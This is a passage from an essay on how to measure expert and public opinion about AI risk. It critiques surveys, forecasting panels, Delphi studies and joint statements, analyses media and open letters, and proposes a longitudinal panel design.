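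Opinions could have shifted a lot even though the median stayed this stable. The 2023 wave recruited from six publication venues instead of two, so the group surveyed changed as well as the year. A growing minority could also become much more worried without moving the median, because the median doesn't depend on how high the answers in the upper half are. On the question that the Harvard survey adapted, the mean was 16.2%. If the lower half of the researchers averaged no more than 5%, the upper half must have averaged at least 27%.

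In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that some of the 2023 questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Answer format also affected results in a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 750,000 times lower when they answered in the form "1 in X". Comparisons over time therefore need identical wording, and very small probabilities need particular care.

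In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than to estimate probabilities. In mid-2024 they invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. The response rate they report, 7.6%, counts everyone who started the survey. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and 4% named worries about alignment and control, which was a separate category. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%.

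O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate. The figure shows that few researchers rank existential risk first, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median, because someone could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

In the same survey, the gap between researchers and the British public depended heavily on the question. Both groups chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the top three harms, so questions about harms alone would have suggested near-agreement. But only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

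### Following the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the panel repeated a question from its opening wave. Panelists estimated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 means an impact comparable to the rise of humans.

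| Group | Mean, summer 2025 | Mean, April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts and superforecasters converged, with the distance between them falling by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, but the distance between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Newcomers can't explain the convergence, because the 264 experts and superforecasters in the comparison all answered both times.

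The average changes were small, but some individuals changed more. While 74% of these participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point. Some of this variation is probably noise, since people rarely give exactly the same answer twice. The scale also measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it will be good or bad, so two groups could converge on it while disagreeing more about the danger.

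The next wave, collected in May and June 2026, included direct questions about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

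Splitting the question like this helps show what people disagree about. Suppose two people accept both of those figures and consider only the slow and rapid scenarios. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 80%, their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 2.8% and 8.4%. Their apparent disagreement about how dangerous AI is comes entirely from their disagreement about how fast it will advance.

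The panel also shows why a single scale from optimism to pessimism is inadequate, since experts expected both more benefit and more disaster than the public did. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the public gave 35%. Yet 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

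Readers can misinterpret even a careful panel's questions. In one early question, panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The institute at first reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. But someone can be certain that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress without giving slow progress a 30% chance. After a reader pointed out the error, the institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

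### Delphi panels

A Delphi study surveys the same people several times within a short period and shows them one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. They wanted to remove disagreement caused by people understanding the question differently, and to leave real disagreement in place. For example, two experts may give very different probabilities of "catastrophe" because one is thinking of extinction and the other of a stock market crash. Their answers may move closer once they share a definition.

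Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if no extra measures were taken to reduce the risks. The average for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 only a 1% chance, even with rapid progress. These figures are not directly comparable, because Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, whereas the institute's panel required more than 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also reported means, which a few high answers can raise.

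Their definition also included the collapse of democratic norms, and they acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. Two experts who both give 20% may therefore agree only by coincidence. A fall in the spread between rounds isn't necessarily evidence of persuasion, because some experts may move towards the majority without learning anything. Comparing the reasons experts wrote in each round would help distinguish persuasion from conformity.

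### Are there two camps of experts?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He concluded that they clustered into two viewpoints. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people could always turn it off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

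The evidence for the clusters is that these beliefs are correlated, but they would also be correlated if people were spread evenly between the two viewpoints instead of forming two groups. The correlations could also be fairly weak, because Field's map of the beliefs includes any correlation of at least 0.25, at which one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. In addition, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both if the same people answered both questions.

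The distance between professions varied greatly from one statement to another. The last column divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of all the answers:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.4 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.2 |
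| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.5 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.3 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 0.1 |

The two groups differed much more about whether people could control AI than about whether it would have drives of its own. However, the published averages for safety researchers all match whole numbers divided by seven, so the group probably had only seven people. Most of them came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

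Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about safety, which would produce the same pattern. Field also had participants read short texts about AI, and their opinions hardly changed. This result doesn't support his explanation, though a five-minute text is a weak test.

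### Opponents who work together

Another way to study a disagreement is to have the two sides discuss it. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and others sceptical, to work out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other.

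They also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best they found would close only about one point of the 20-point gap in expectation. The median forecasts for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

The choice of scale matters when the probabilities are this small. If the sceptics had moved from 0.12% to 1.2%, the gap would have shrunk by about one percentage point. But they would have considered catastrophe ten times as likely, which could easily change how much they thought was worth spending to prevent it. Researchers should report the ratio between groups as well as the difference.

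In April 2025, two widely read essays made opposing forecasts. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would transform the world within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that its effects would be gradual, like those of electricity. In November the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with 11 points of agreement, including that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret and rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

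The statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where members of both teams looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. They still disagreed about the longer term, including whether AI that automates AI research would improve explosively, and whether people could control very advanced systems without solving alignment. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar pattern in interviews with 25 leading researchers. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents would gradually become autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen afterwards. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading AI companies were.

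The joint statement doesn't by itself show convergence, because nobody had measured the teams' agreement on these 11 points earlier. It does record one change in forecasts. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that could do virtually everything people can. By November these had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033. That brought them slightly closer to their opponents, though they attributed the shift to events and improvements in their model.

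The teams' other essays, read alone, give a different impression. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team argued against six of their opponents' theses. The other team's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find. Rebuttals concentrate on disagreements and joint statements on agreements, so a sample with more of one than the other will distort the measurement. Researchers should record each document's type and compare only documents of the same type.

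### News, social media and open letters

News coverage is easy to collect, but articles are even less independent of one another than papers. Fortune republished the Associated Press report by Ortutay and Sanders as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), so a tally of articles would count one report on one poll twice. The first step is therefore to remove copies, and the next is to identify who is making each claim, because a newspaper that quotes an alarming forecast isn't necessarily endorsing it.

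Reporters also choose whom to quote. Suppose 90 of 100 researchers put the risk at 5% and ten put it at 50%, for an average of 9.5%. If half of all quotations come from those ten, the average quoted estimate will be 27.5%. Expert opinion could therefore appear to change when reporters have only started quoting different researchers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming coverage reduces concern about present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate ones. An analysis of news or posts should therefore code the two concerns separately, since more of one doesn't imply less of the other.

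Engagement on social media is a poor measure of agreement. Coxon's post had 119,000 likes, or one for every 200 views, and there is no way to tell what the other viewers thought. Coxon also wrote in the post that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public forecasts understate their worry, and a sudden rise in the risk they state might only mean that they have begun to speak openly.

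Open letters make everyone who signs appear to hold the same view. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but it doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the labs are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Another, Laura Weidinger, began her comment with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". Coders should record that both support the specific request, without inferring how likely either thinks a catastrophe is. They also shouldn't treat employees who didn't sign as opponents, since some may never have seen the letter.

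### A design for the public debate

A better study would follow the same people, ask them about dated events, and record who attacks whom in public. It could start with 200 people who have written or spoken publicly about AI risk, half of them worried and half sceptical according to their earlier statements. The team would keep these labels fixed, so that someone who changes their mind stays in the same group.

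Every six months, the participants would answer identically worded questions. Some would be about the long term, such as the probability of a defined catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and if it progresses rapidly. Others would ask which policies they support. The rest would ask whether particular events will happen by a stated date, so that the team can score the answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that such scoring is feasible. The median forecast for AI research benchmarks was mostly accurate. Most of those forecasters thought AI might have extremely bad consequences, but their accuracy about one year's benchmarks is only weak evidence that they are right about that.

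The 2025 workshop shows that many questions with a set resolution date will fail to separate the two sides. The team should therefore test a long list and keep those on which the groups' medians differ by at least 20 points. It should also ask participants in advance how each answer would change their long-term forecasts. Suppose a worried participant, now at 20%, would move to 25% if an event happened and 15% if it didn't, while a sceptic at 0.5% would move to 2% or 0.3%. The gap between them would widen to 23 points if the event happened and narrow to about 15 if it didn't. After the resolution date, the team can check whether participants changed their forecasts as they said they would.

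If individual forecasts typically change by about 15 points between waves, a change of less than about 4 points in the distance between two groups of 100 could be due to chance. The team could recruit newcomers in each wave to keep up with the debate, but should report their answers separately. It should also compare the first answers of people who drop out with those of people who stay, because the panel will appear to have become less worried if its most worried members leave.

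To measure hostility, the team would collect the participants' essays, posts, interviews and testimony, and find every reference to someone in the other group. Coders who don't know the speaker's group would mark each reference as agreeing, neutral, disputing a claim or attacking a person. "Her forecast ignores the cost of electricity" disputes a claim, while "she is a doomer who wants attention" attacks a person. The results should show who is referring to whom, as the signed network of Dutch tweets does, because one side may do most of the attacking.

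With 150 such references per wave, a rise in personal attacks from 20% to 35% would be clear if the references were independent. But a few people will write many of them, so the team should also calculate the rate for each author and average those rates. If attacks rise overall but hardly change for the typical author, a small number of very active people are responsible.
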